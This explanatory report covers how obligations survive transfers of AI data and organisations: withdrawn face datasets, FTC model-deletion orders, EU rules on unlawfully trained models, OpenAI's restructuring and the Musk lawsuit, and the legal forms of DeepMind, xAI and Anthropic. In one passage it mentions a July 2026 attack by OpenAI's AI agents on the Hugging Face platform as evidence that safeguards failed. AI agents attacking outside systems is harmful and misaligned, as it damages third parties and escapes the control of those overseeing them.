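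The owners didn't clearly explain why they withdrew the datasets, which may have led more people to keep using copies. Microsoft said it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over", which gave people no reason to stop using copies they already had. The researcher behind Duke's dataset apologised to students for breaking the university's ethics rules, but the dataset's official page disappeared without explanation.

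Newer measurements are few and hard to compare. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found four GitHub projects using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, but it searched for the dataset's name, whereas Peng and colleagues, who found 21, looked for particular kinds of model trained on it. Publishers have started to act in some cases. Springer Nature took action on nearly 40 publications whose models were trained on children's faces used without consent, according to Retraction Watch's *'Comically bad' datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes*.

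*Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) found a similar problem in text. It searched for 38,422 retracted papers in peS2o, a large collection of research papers for training language models, and estimated that about a third were there. In 79% of a checked sample, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. These papers are not personal data, but the result suggests that copies of withdrawn material rarely include a notice of the withdrawal.

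### Orders to delete models

The United States has no general rule on purpose limitation. The FTC can act when a company deceives people about how it uses their data, and it has increasingly demanded that companies destroy models built from wrongly obtained data as well as the data itself. An order to destroy such models is called a model deletion order, or algorithmic disgorgement.

Everalbum, a Californian company, ran a photo storage app called Ever and used its customers' pictures to develop face recognition, which it sold to businesses. It told users that face recognition would be off unless they turned it on. According to the FTC, the feature was on by default for everyone outside three US states and the European Union, and those users couldn't turn it off. Everalbum also kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them.

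In January 2021, the FTC announced a settlement requiring Everalbum to delete those photographs, the numerical descriptions of faces it had made without express consent, and the models it had developed with users' pictures. In a statement quoted in World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent setting face recognition settlement*, Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, wrote that the company had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception". He pointed out that earlier settlements had let companies keep such technology.

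MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms* reports that Everalbum carried on as Paravision, a face recognition business, despite losing its algorithms. Paravision said it had released a new model, made without Ever users' data, in September 2020, four months before the FTC announced the settlement. So the company had probably already replaced the model it was ordered to delete.

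In March 2022 the FTC used the same remedy in a case about children's data. WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, owned Kurbo, a weight management app for children as young as eight. The US government alleged that the sign-up process encouraged children under 13 to claim to be older, and that WW collected their weight, food and activity data without properly notifying parents or getting their consent. WW agreed to pay $1.5 million, delete the data and destroy any models or algorithms derived from it. The government's public account didn't identify a particular model, so outsiders cannot tell how much WW lost.

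### Unlawful training under the GDPR

European regulators can also order deletion, but they must consider whether this is proportionate. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national regulators, and its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) advises them on models trained on unlawfully processed data. A regulator may fine the developer, temporarily restrict the processing or order the developer to erase part of the dataset. If these measures aren't enough, the regulator may order the erasure of the whole dataset or the model, taking into account whether retraining would solve the problem.

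Suppose a clinic trains a chatbot on patients' letters without a legal basis. The opinion distinguishes three situations:

- **The model still contains personal data and the clinic runs it.** The regulator decides case by case whether the unlawful training makes the later use unlawful too. If it orders the clinic to delete the data, the clinic can't go on using them through the model.
- **The model still contains personal data and a company takes it over.** The company must make a suitable check of where the data came from. It can't ignore a ruling by a court or regulator that the training was unlawful.
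- **The clinic makes the model anonymous first.** The GDPR then doesn't apply to running the model, and the unlawful training shouldn't affect its later use, whoever runs it.

A model is anonymous only if the chance of extracting training data about individuals from it, or obtaining such data through queries, is insignificant. Regulators have to check this rather than rely on the developer's claim.

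The rule on takeovers partly follows the continuity view, because a buyer has to ask about acts it had no part in. The rule on anonymous models follows the separate-acts view. It makes sense if data protection exists only to protect people from the use of their information, since such a model reveals nothing about them. But it also lets one organisation break the law and another get a usable product, which is close to laundering. The regulator can still punish the first organisation, but that may be a small research group with little money. Italian law is stricter about the data themselves, and the opinion cites a provision under which nobody may use data processed in breach of data protection rules.

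A face recognition model could qualify for the exemption. Its weights contain patterns for comparing faces, and it may be impossible to recover any particular photograph or name from them. The people pictured in MegaFace would then have a claim over the photographs but perhaps not over a model trained on them.

### Whether deletion works after copying

Deletion works best when one company holds the data and the model and has shared neither. Even then, the regulator usually relies on the company's own certification that it deleted them. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave about three million user photographs to Clarifai, a face recognition company, without telling the users. The FTC settled with OkCupid in March 2026. The next month Clarifai, which the FTC had not accused of wrongdoing, certified that it had deleted the photographs, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3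 million OkCupid user photos*. PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026) reports that Clarifai told a member of Congress it had also deleted the models trained on them and had never shared the data. If Clarifai's account is accurate, the deletion was complete, but it came 12 years after the transfer.

An order against the original holder is not enough once other people have copies. To address this, the FTC's 2023 settlement with Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used face recognition on shoppers, required the company to delete the images and the algorithms developed from them, and to instruct third parties to do the same. This can work with a few known suppliers, but it would not have worked for MS-Celeb-1M, which users could download from file-sharing sites without giving their names. European regulators can pursue each organisation that runs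 a model containing personal data, but they have to find the organisation first.

Building on a model makes deletion harder still. A fine-tuned version keeps most of what its parent learned, so deleting only the parent achieves little. A broad enough order can cover such versions. JOLT Digest, a Harvard law journal's online publication, describes the Everalbum order as reaching models developed "in any part" with the biometric data. But a company might use the old model to label new, lawfully obtained photographs, and train a replacement on the labels. The replacement would contain none of the original pictures or weights, and an inspector would need the company's training records to discover the connection.

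Removing individual people's data from a finished model is an alternative to destroying the model. The only certain method is to retrain the model without their data, which can be very expensive if it is large. Faster methods, known as machine unlearning, adjust the weights so that the model behaves as if it had never been trained on the data, but proving that nothing remains is difficult. In a commentary on the EDPB's opinion, Velli (2024) warns that erasure may be technically complex for models that learn from data.

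Deletion also can't take back what a company has already gained from the model, such as customers, investment and knowledge of which methods work. A company that expects to replace its model every year may accept losing an old one. The threat of deletion is much stronger if the regulator acts before release, while the company still needs the model and nobody else has a copy.

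## OpenAI's change from charity to company

Sometimes the organisation itself changes status. OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity that did research, and the same charity now controls a company that sells ChatGPT. This caused a dispute because donors had given money, and the state had given tax relief, for a stated purpose; the dispute did not depend on anyone copying a dataset or handing over a file. OpenAI's purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. By AGI it means highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people.

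### Why a charity's assets are tied to its purpose

A charity has no owners, so nobody may take the value it builds up for themselves. It has to get fair value for anything it sells and use the proceeds for its purpose. Without these rules, anyone could collect tax-free donations, use them to build something valuable and then keep it.

The easy cases are those in which assets leave a charity and it gets nothing in return. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from its lawyers to California's attorney general, discusses two of them. In *Lynch v. Spilman* (1967), a nonprofit had allegedly given its members assets held in trust for charity. In a 1953 case, the assets of the Los Angeles County Pioneer Society had allegedly gone to its members when it dissolved.

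An exchange is harder to judge. If a charity sells a building, a valuer can say whether the price was fair, but control over a powerful technology has no market price to check the directors' decision against.

As with other charities, a public official has to enforce OpenAI's purpose on the public's behalf. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity". California's attorney general has primary responsibility for supervising charitable assets in that state, even if the charity is incorporated in another. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and based in San Francisco, so both officials had a say in the recapitalization.

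A donor who attached no written conditions to a gift usually can't sue a charity without relator status, which is the attorney general's permission to sue in the state's name. The restriction exists because a charity might otherwise face contradictory demands, some from people with a business interest in the outcome. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a competitor, asked California for this status, and the state refused in April 2025. The drawback of this system is that a single official can settle the public's claim on terms that many donors dislike.

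### From nonprofit to public benefit corporation

OpenAI's founders expected to pay for their research with donations. OpenAI says the cost of computing power made that impossible. GPT-3, the language model it released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times as much computing as the first GPT model had two years earlier.

In 2019 the nonprofit's board created a "capped-profit" subsidiary. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit, and any profit beyond it would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit moved some of its assets into the subsidiary in exchange for a capped stake. OpenAI says an independent valuation supported the value of that stake. The nonprofit's board kept control of the subsidiary. OpenAI warned investors that its duty to the mission came before any obligation to make a profit, and that it might never make one. Microsoft still invested billions of dollars, without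 getting a vote on the board.

The board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. It had a clear legal right to do so but could not make the dismissal last. Nearly all the employees backed Altman, and he returned within days. Critics have attributed the employees' support to their financial stakes in the company. OpenAI calls that claim outrageous and says there is no evidence for it.

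OpenAI next proposed a restructuring in which the nonprofit would no longer oversee the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review on 9 October 2024, and California investigated too. On 9 April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, to step in. On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. In its own announcement, Delaware credits "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general, while OpenAI says its board decided this after talks with them and with civic leaders.

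OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025, removing the caps on profit and turning the capped-profit business into OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. Its directors must normally balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and kept the power to appoint the directors. Microsoft received about 27%.

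### OpenAI's defence and its critics

OpenAI wrote its letter to Bonta on 15 May 2025, ten days after it gave up the plan to end nonprofit control. It could therefore answer the petition's main complaint by saying that nobody was proposing to end that control.

The petitioners also argued that OpenAI held everything it owned in charitable trust and had failed to protect it. OpenAI replied that its charitable assets were mainly its stakes in the business, and that it had never used these for a private purpose. It said it had transferred other assets in 2019 at fair value. It also argued that giving employees shares in the profits served the mission, because it could not have hired them otherwise.

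OpenAI also argued that it needed the change to survive. Many potential investors had turned it down because it couldn't offer them ordinary shares, and those who did invest had made their funding conditional on a new structure. OpenAI said that if it fell behind, companies with no charitable mission would build AGI instead.

This reasonably explains why a research charity would want a commercial subsidiary, but it sets no obvious limit on how far the terms can be loosened. Rivals will probably always be raising more money, and investors can always ask for more in return. OpenAI presented the 2019 caps as a safeguard that made outside investment compatible with its mission, then removed them six years later because it needed outside investment.

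The letter cites Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, to show that a charity can own a business. But the Mozilla Foundation owns all of the Mozilla Corporation, so it doesn't have to satisfy outside shareholders. The comparison supports OpenAI's right to have a subsidiary, which few critics deny, but we can learn little from it about a subsidiary in which others hold about three-quarters of the shares.

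The petitioners compared OpenAI to the nonprofit health insurers that became companies in the 1990s. They wanted Bonta to have the charitable assets properly valued and to pass them to charities independent of OpenAI, much as California had done with Blue Cross. OpenAI answered that the nonprofit wasn't converting or selling anything, and that the health cases rested on a statute about health facilities. The distinction is reasonable legally but less convincing economically, because the nonprofit did exchange its claim on the profits for a different one, and somebody had to decide whether the exchange was fair.

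A more sceptical view is that the legal form hardly matters. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compares OpenAI with Google and Anthropic, which have quite different structures, and argues that all three resolve conflicts in favour of financial interest. AI needs so much capital that investors have a strong position under any structure. If Lévesque is right, the terms the attorneys general negotiated can delay investors' pressure but not remove it.

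### Profit caps compared with a 26% stake

Whether the nonprofit got a good price depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Under the caps on investors' profits, the nonprofit was last in line to be paid, but there was no limit on what it could receive. With ordinary shares, it gets a percentage of all the value paid out to shareholders, starting with the first dollar, but no more than that percentage.

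The calculations below use invented but plausible figures. Suppose investors had put in $20 billion with an average cap of 20 times their money, so that the first $400 billion went to them. (The cap was 100 times for the earliest investors and lower for later ones.) The nonprofit would have received everything above $400 billion. Suppose also that, under the new terms, the nonprofit keeps 26% of the company's eventual value.

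| Total value of the company | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Nonprofit's share with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | Nothing | $52 billion |
| $500 billion | $100 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $600 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.6 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The two arrangements pay the same at about $540 billion. If the capped claims had totaled $1 trillion instead of $400 billion, that point would be about $1.35 trillion.

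On these assumptions, the new terms are better for the nonprofit if OpenAI does moderately well and far worse if it does extremely well. If the company were going to be worth either $200 billion or $5 trillion, the nonprofit would get more on average under the old caps as long as the chance of $5 trillion was above about 1.6%. The founders set up the charity for the case of extreme success, in which one company builds AGI and becomes enormously rich.

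OpenAI would object that the table assumes the company would be worth the same under both structures, even though the caps were discouraging investors. A 26% stake in a $1 trillion company is worth $260 billion. Under the old capped structure, the nonprofit would have received that much if the company were worth $660 billion. So the nonprofit would have gained from the change if OpenAI reached $1 trillion under the new structure but would have stayed below $660 billion under the old one.

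The example leaves out the small capped stake that the nonprofit already had and a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Counting the stake would favour the old terms a little, and counting the warrant would favour the new ones. The new terms also become less favourable when the company issues shares, because the nonprofit's 26% shrinks. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring, puts the stake at about $130 billion when the deal closed. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. The campaign calculates that if all of that was for new shares, the nonprofit's stake fell to 22.3%, worth about $190 billion.

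Even the campaigners see an advantage in the new arrangement because it lets the nonprofit start spending now. Under the caps, the nonprofit might have waited decades to receive any money, or never received any.

### The California memorandum

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October, deals mainly with control. In 28 numbered paragraphs, OpenAI makes several commitments, and the Attorney General agrees in return not to object to the restructuring. The lawyer who signed for the nonprofit worked for its for-profit subsidiary.

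The public benefit corporation (PBC) must have the same mission as the nonprofit and can't change it without the nonprofit's written approval. The PBC must also publish the OpenAI Charter, which includes a promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first. The memorandum fixes the nonprofit's mission only "as of the Recapitalization", so it doesn't prevent a later change by itself, though general charity law would limit one.

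The nonprofit holds special Class N shares that give it the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and a power to remove them. Any sale of the company, and nearly any issue of new shares that carry a vote on directors, also needs the nonprofit's approval. This control doesn't depend on the 26% stake, so the nonprofit could sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the board. But the nonprofit's board is free to give up the Class N shares, and most of its members also sit on the PBC's board.

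OpenAI promised to keep the boards of the nonprofit and the PBC partly separate. Within a year, at least one nonprofit director besides the chair of the safety committee had to serve only on the nonprofit's board. A majority of the PBC's directors must be independent, and the PBC's board itself decides who qualifies. Directors who sit on both boards must take yearly training on their separate duties from outside lawyers and the PBC's chief compliance officer.

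On safety and security, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, not the financial interests of stockholders or anyone else. This is much stricter than the ordinary balancing rule for a public benefit corporation. Read literally, it bars the directors from approving a risky release on the ground that a higher share price would help the nonprofit, which is itself a stockholder, fund more medical research.

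The memorandum doesn't define "safety and security", and its effect depends heavily on what the words cover. They surely cover a decision to release a model that can help with cyberattacks. It is less clear whether they cover a military contract, a decision to train a bigger model, or a cut in the testing budget.

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit. It can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, and can halt a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. A contract between the nonprofit and the public benefit corporation (PBC) must give the committee an effective right of approval over the PBC's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a PBC director, but can attend all the PBC's board meetings and must receive the same information as its directors.

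The committee's members are part-time, so they also need help. The PBC must provide staff, technology and research access free of charge if the nonprofit reasonably requires them, and the nonprofit's board settles disagreements. These terms are generous, but they help only if the board requests the support.

The nonprofit must tell the attorney general at least 21 days before it consents to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission, a significant loss of its own Class N rights or a move of either organization's headquarters out of California. The period doesn't start until the notice is complete, and the attorney general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. He can't veto a change, so he would have to go to court to stop it. Senior PBC staff must be available to meet his office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee must be available twice a year. The PBC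 must also publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards the mission.

Delaware obtained largely the same terms in a separate Statement of No Objection. Jennings had hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, to examine the deal, partly to ensure that the nonprofit was treated fairly in financial terms. Only the California agreement contains the promises about headquarters. Delaware's announcement puts more weight on the nonprofit's access to the PBC's models, research and staff.

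In the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said the concessions would ensure that charitable assets are used for their intended purpose. The concessions illustrate the new-terms view well, since officials accepted the shift and used it to obtain new obligations. Their main weakness is enforcement. Only the two parties can rely on the memorandum, which sets no penalties and sends disputes to a court in San Francisco. Bonta had the most influence while he could still object to the deal. However, he reserved his other legal rights, and OpenAI can't end the agreement without California's consent.

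### *Musk v. Altman*

Musk meanwhile tried to enforce the founding purpose as a donor. He had sued in 2024, saying that Altman and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, had taken $38 million he gave to a charity and turned it into a business worth $800 billion. Two claims reached the jury: breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Donors usually can't sue to enforce a charity's purpose, but the first claim avoided that bar because it rested on the theory that Musk had created a trust by giving the money for a specific charitable purpose. OpenAI said he had donated without conditions. Musk also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach.

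In his lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk asked for hundreds of billions of dollars, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Shortly before the trial, he asked that any damages go to OpenAI's charity. An expert witness for Musk attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to his donations.

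The trial in Oakland, California, lasted three weeks. The Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop takes over and sells the Picassos. Altman and Brockman testified that Musk had demanded control of the company, stopped funding it when they refused, and sued only after he had started a competitor. Molo confronted Brockman with an entry from Brockman's journal, which said it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit without Musk.

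On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors decided, in less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring the charitable trust claim, so his 2024 suit was in time only if the claim arose in 2021 or later. OpenAI said the three-year period had started by 2019, when it set up the for-profit subsidiary. Musk said that the breach wasn't complete, or that he didn't know of it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment, which he said removed the profit caps. This was hard to argue because OpenAI had told Bonta in May 2025 that the capped structure was still in place. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict and said that substantial evidence supported it.

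According to The Decoder (2026), the verdict form shows that the jury answered only the questions about timing. It didn't decide whether Musk's gifts created a charitable trust, whether anyone breached it, or whether a charity may exchange its claim on unlimited profits for a minority stake. Both sides have overstated the result. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, said the jurors had found that Musk's stories were "not facts", while Musk wrote that the only question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen the charity.

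Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, but no ruling had been reported by early December 2026. He would first have to overturn the finding that he sued too late, and even a win would probably lead to another trial rather than a ruling on charity law. The attorneys general were not parties to the case, so the verdict doesn't stop them from suing.

### The first year under the agreement

Two campaigns have published most of what is known about how well OpenAI has kept its promises. Staff at two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, wrote Not For Private Gain's September 2026 report. The *OpenAI Report Card*, published a month later, grades OpenAI and starts from the view that it was "never realistic" to expect the company to put its mission first. Both publications are useful for their documents and dates, but their verdicts come from people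 who opposed the deal.

The September report rates OpenAI compliant on five of 20 commitments and presumes compliance on another eight because nothing public suggests a breach. It rates three as potentially noncompliant, one as partially met and one as uncertain. It leaves open the remaining two, which concern the extra nonprofit director and the annual report. For many of the commitments, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI is complying.

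The best evidence that the safety committee has real power is Kolter's testimony in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. He said the committee had twice formally asked the company to delay a model's release, and that in other cases its requests for more data had delayed a release before the final review. He said nobody at the company had resisted. This is encouraging, but the public doesn't know which models were involved, how long the delays lasted or how much they cost. Trying to stop a release that the company badly needed would be a harder test of the committee's power.

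There is less evidence that the committee has the resources it needs. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, and those announced were for grants and general operations. By September it still had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a grantmaking organisation. His description fits the staffing but not the memorandum, which gives a nonprofit committee the final decision on releases. The *OpenAI Report Card* slightly overstates the memorandum when it presents proper staffing of the committee as the Foundation's duty. The memorandum expressly obliges the PBC to provide what the nonprofit reasonably requires, so there may be no breach if nobody at the nonprofit has asked for staff.

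The campaigners also doubt that OpenAI has followed the mission-only rule, mainly because of incidents such as the July 2026 attack by its AI agents on the Hugging Face platform. The attack is strong evidence that safeguards failed, but the rule is about what directors consider beforehand, which the attack doesn't show. Minutes of the relevant meetings would be much better evidence. When California sued over the attack in November, the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* named both the Foundation and the PBC, but its first page cited statutes on unfair competition and nuisance, not charity law.

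The overlap between the nonprofit's and the PBC's boards has changed only slightly. In July 2026 OpenAI appointed David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Vélez runs Nubank and Vince runs the bank BNY, and both companies are OpenAI customers. On 9 September OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, only to the nonprofit's board. He and Kolter are now the only directors among the nonprofit's 11 who do not also sit on the PBC's board.

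The *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that Christiano's appointment met the one-year deadline but criticizes OpenAI for acting at the last minute, although about seven weeks remained. On a stricter reading, California's phrase "at least one current NFP director" might mean someone who was already on the nonprofit's board in October 2025 and would have to leave the company's board. Delaware's summary asks only for two nonprofit-only directors, and nobody seems to be insisting on the stricter reading. Those two directors can raise questions and draw attention to problems, but they can't outvote the other nine.

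The same campaigners list business deals in which OpenAI's leaders had a personal interest. About two months after the memorandum, for example, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras. The campaigners say that Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares in Cerebras. Such a deal can be proper if those with an interest disclose it and leave the decision to others. OpenAI hasn't published the details of its conflict of interest policy, so it is hard to check whether that happened.

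The OpenAI Foundation lists life sciences and protection against AI risks among its first programmes. In March 2026 it planned to spend at least $1 billion within a year, a huge sum for a new foundation but only about half a percent of its stake in the company. A private foundation would have to pay out about 5%, or nearly $10 billion, but this rule doesn't apply to OpenAI's nonprofit. Selling shares takes time, and hurried grants are often bad ones. Still, a slow start is hard to reconcile with Altman's statement that he expects to have a system he would call AGI by the end of 2026.

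It is also unclear whose purpose some of the Foundation's spending serves. In June the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to contribute from their ordinary corporate funds. If the PBC would otherwise have paid, the Foundation's contribution saved the PBC money.

The annual report could answer many of these questions. Not For Private Gain had found no such report by September 2026, and there was still no sign of one in early December, more than 13 months after the restructuring. The memorandum doesn't give a date for the first report, so OpenAI could argue that it has until the end of 2026, but "at least annually" more naturally means that the first report was due by late October. The contract that gives the safety committee its right of approval is not public either, though the attorney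 general should have a copy.

### What a share listing could change

OpenAI's finance chief told employees in August 2026 that the company would be public in 2027 or sooner. A listing wouldn't by itself end the nonprofit's control, because the Class N shares can stay in place when the company sells ordinary shares. Under the memorandum, OpenAI would have to notify the attorney general only if the plan to list also involved something the memorandum specifies, such as a reduction in the nonprofit's rights. The campaigners want OpenAI to confirm that both those rights and the safety committee's contract will remain in force after a listing.

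Investors might still ask for changes, since they may dislike a company whose directors they can't choose and whose products a committee can stop for reasons unrelated to profit. If enough of them demanded a discount, the nonprofit's board would be under pressure to give up some of its power to raise the share price. The board would also have a financial reason to agree, because the nonprofit's grants depend on the value of its shares.

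A daily share price would also make the financial cost of caution visible. If the safety committee halted an important release and the shares fell by 10%, the nonprofit would lose about $19 billion on a stake worth $190 billion. Under the mission-only rule, directors would have to ignore that loss when deciding. If shareholders sued, a court would have its first chance to interpret the rule.

A stock market listing would help outsiders in one respect, because US securities law would require OpenAI to disclose its risks, who controls it and its larger dealings with companies in which its directors have an interest. The share prospectus might reveal more about the nonprofit's actual powers than OpenAI has published since the restructuring, and OpenAI would be liable to investors if it misled them.

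## How other AI organisations changed their legal form

OpenAI had to negotiate with two attorneys general because it was a charity. Most AI organisations that promise to serve the public are not charities, so no official has the job of protecting their stated purpose. Some have become public benefit corporations, while others have relied on an agreement with a buyer or on their founders' promises, but none of these arrangements is really tested until keeping the promise would cost a lot of money.

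### What a PBC's directors owe, and to whom

The directors of any Delaware public benefit corporation, including OpenAI's business and Anthropic, must balance shareholders' interests against the public benefit named in its charter and the interests of people it affects. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* does not specify how much weight each interest should get. Directors meet the duty if their decision is informed and disinterested, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". This standard equally protects boards that give up profit for safety and boards that consider a model's risks and release it anyway.

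In July 2026 a Delaware court applied these rules to a change of control, in the first written decision to do so. MPower Financing, a PBC that makes student loans, was short of cash, and a committee of independent directors accepted a rescue deal that let two lenders raise their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other shareholders sued, arguing that the directors should have sought the best price. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) explains that directors of an ordinary Delaware company have that duty when they sell control, but that the court held PBC directors do not and dismissed the case. The shareholders had conceded that the committee was independent, and challenged only its search for better offers, not how it balanced the other interests. The board of an AI company that is a PBC could therefore reject the highest bid on safety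 grounds, but it is not required to.

Only shareholders can sue over the balancing duty. Someone harmed by an AI model may have other claims, but directors owe that person no duty under the public benefit clause. The shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed on a national exchange, at least $2 million in shares, whichever is less. In a private company worth $500 billion, they would need $10 billion in shares. After a stock market listing, a modest foundation could own enough shares to sue, but it would still have to overcome the directors' protection. Directors without a conflict of interest also rarely have to pay damages for getting the balance wrong.

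Shareholders can remove the public benefit fairly easily. When Delaware created the PBC in 2013, dropping the benefit required the votes of two-thirds of the shares. Legislators abolished that requirement in 2020, so the ordinary rule for changing a charter now applies. The board proposes the change, and a majority of the voting shares must approve it. A company can set a higher threshold in its charter.

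ProMarket's *Who Will Enforce AI's Social Purpose?* (2024) argues that a social mission is credible only if outsiders have both the power and the incentive to enforce it. Shareholders of a public benefit corporation (PBC) have some power, but many would earn more if the company ignored its mission. They may also know little about its progress on that mission, because a PBC has to report to them on its public benefit only every two years. It does not have to report to anyone else.

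### Four organisations

The table compares the AI laboratory DeepMind, Elon Musk's company xAI, Anthropic, and LMArena, a website that ranks AI models.

| | Original promise | Legal form | Who could change it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | An ethics board, agreed at its sale to Google in 2014 | Subsidiary of an ordinary company | Google | Google ended talks on independence in 2021 |
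| xAI | A positive impact on society and the environment | Nevada benefit corporation | Its board and shareholders | It dropped the status in 2024 and joined SpaceX in 2026 |
| Anthropic | Responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit | Delaware PBC, with a trust that elects most directors | Its board and shareholders, with limits that protect the trust | It kept both when it listed in 2026, but gave its founders a majority of general votes |
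| LMArena | A neutral and open ranking | University project, then a company | Its founders | It raised $100 million in 2025 and began selling evaluations |

### DeepMind's ethics board

Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. The founders asked for an ethics board as a condition of the sale, and reportedly also got a promise that Google would not use their technology for military purposes or surveillance. Google never published the board's membership. In 2019 the magazine *1843* reported that an agreement signed around the time of the sale would give the board control of any artificial general intelligence DeepMind built. This would be a remarkable concession, but no such technology existed, and outsiders could hardly enforce an agreement they had never seen.

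DeepMind's leaders spent years seeking a legal form of their own. According to a Wall Street Journal report in May 2021, they considered a structure used by nonprofits, among other ideas, because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. Google called off the talks that spring. The Journal reported that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

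DeepMind had little bargaining power by then. It lost about £477 million in 2019, and Google wrote off £1.1 billion of its debts that year. An independent DeepMind would have needed Google to keep paying for research it no longer controlled, or another funder. In April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group. The merged group develops Gemini, Google's main commercial model. In February 2025, Google dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance.

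DeepMind never got a public-interest legal form, so its case isn't evidence that such a form fails under pressure. Its founders had the most power before the sale, when they could still refuse it, but they accepted promises that depended on Google to keep them.

### xAI's 14 months as a benefit corporation

Musk formed xAI in Nevada on 9 March 2023, according to the state's register (SilverFlume, *Filing History*, 2023). It was a benefit corporation, Nevada's equivalent of a PBC. According to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, its stated purpose was to have a significant positive effect on society and the environment overall, and Nevada law required a yearly outside assessment and a public report. On paper, these requirements are stricter than Delaware's.

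xAI ended this status in May 2024 without announcing it, as MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* reports, citing CNBC and state records. At the time Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its own public purpose. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, one of the groups behind the campaign against OpenAI's restructuring, found the change in the records. xAI had apparently never published an impact report. A year after the change, Musk's lawyer still described xAI as a public benefit corporation in a court filing against OpenAI, which suggests that the status had made little difference to how the company worked.

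xAI announced $6 billion in new investment later that same month. The timing makes commercial pressure a plausible explanation, but Anthropic was raising billions as a PBC, so investors in AI clearly don't insist on an ordinary company. It may simply have been easier for xAI to drop the duty than to write the reports. When SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026, no public benefit duty was left for the two boards to consider.

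### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Common Wealth's *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI* attributes some of their departures to OpenAI's move to a capped-profit structure. They made Anthropic a public benefit corporation, but shareholders elect the directors of such a company, so the founders added the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its main feature, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), is a special class of shares, Class T, that lets the trustees elect a growing number of directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the arrangements are meant to keep the five trustees free of any financial interest in the company.

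Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), written for investors, describes control as split between the trust and the seven founders. The trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors. The founders jointly hold a single Class F share with 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Anthropic had asked its existing shareholders to approve this share in September, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

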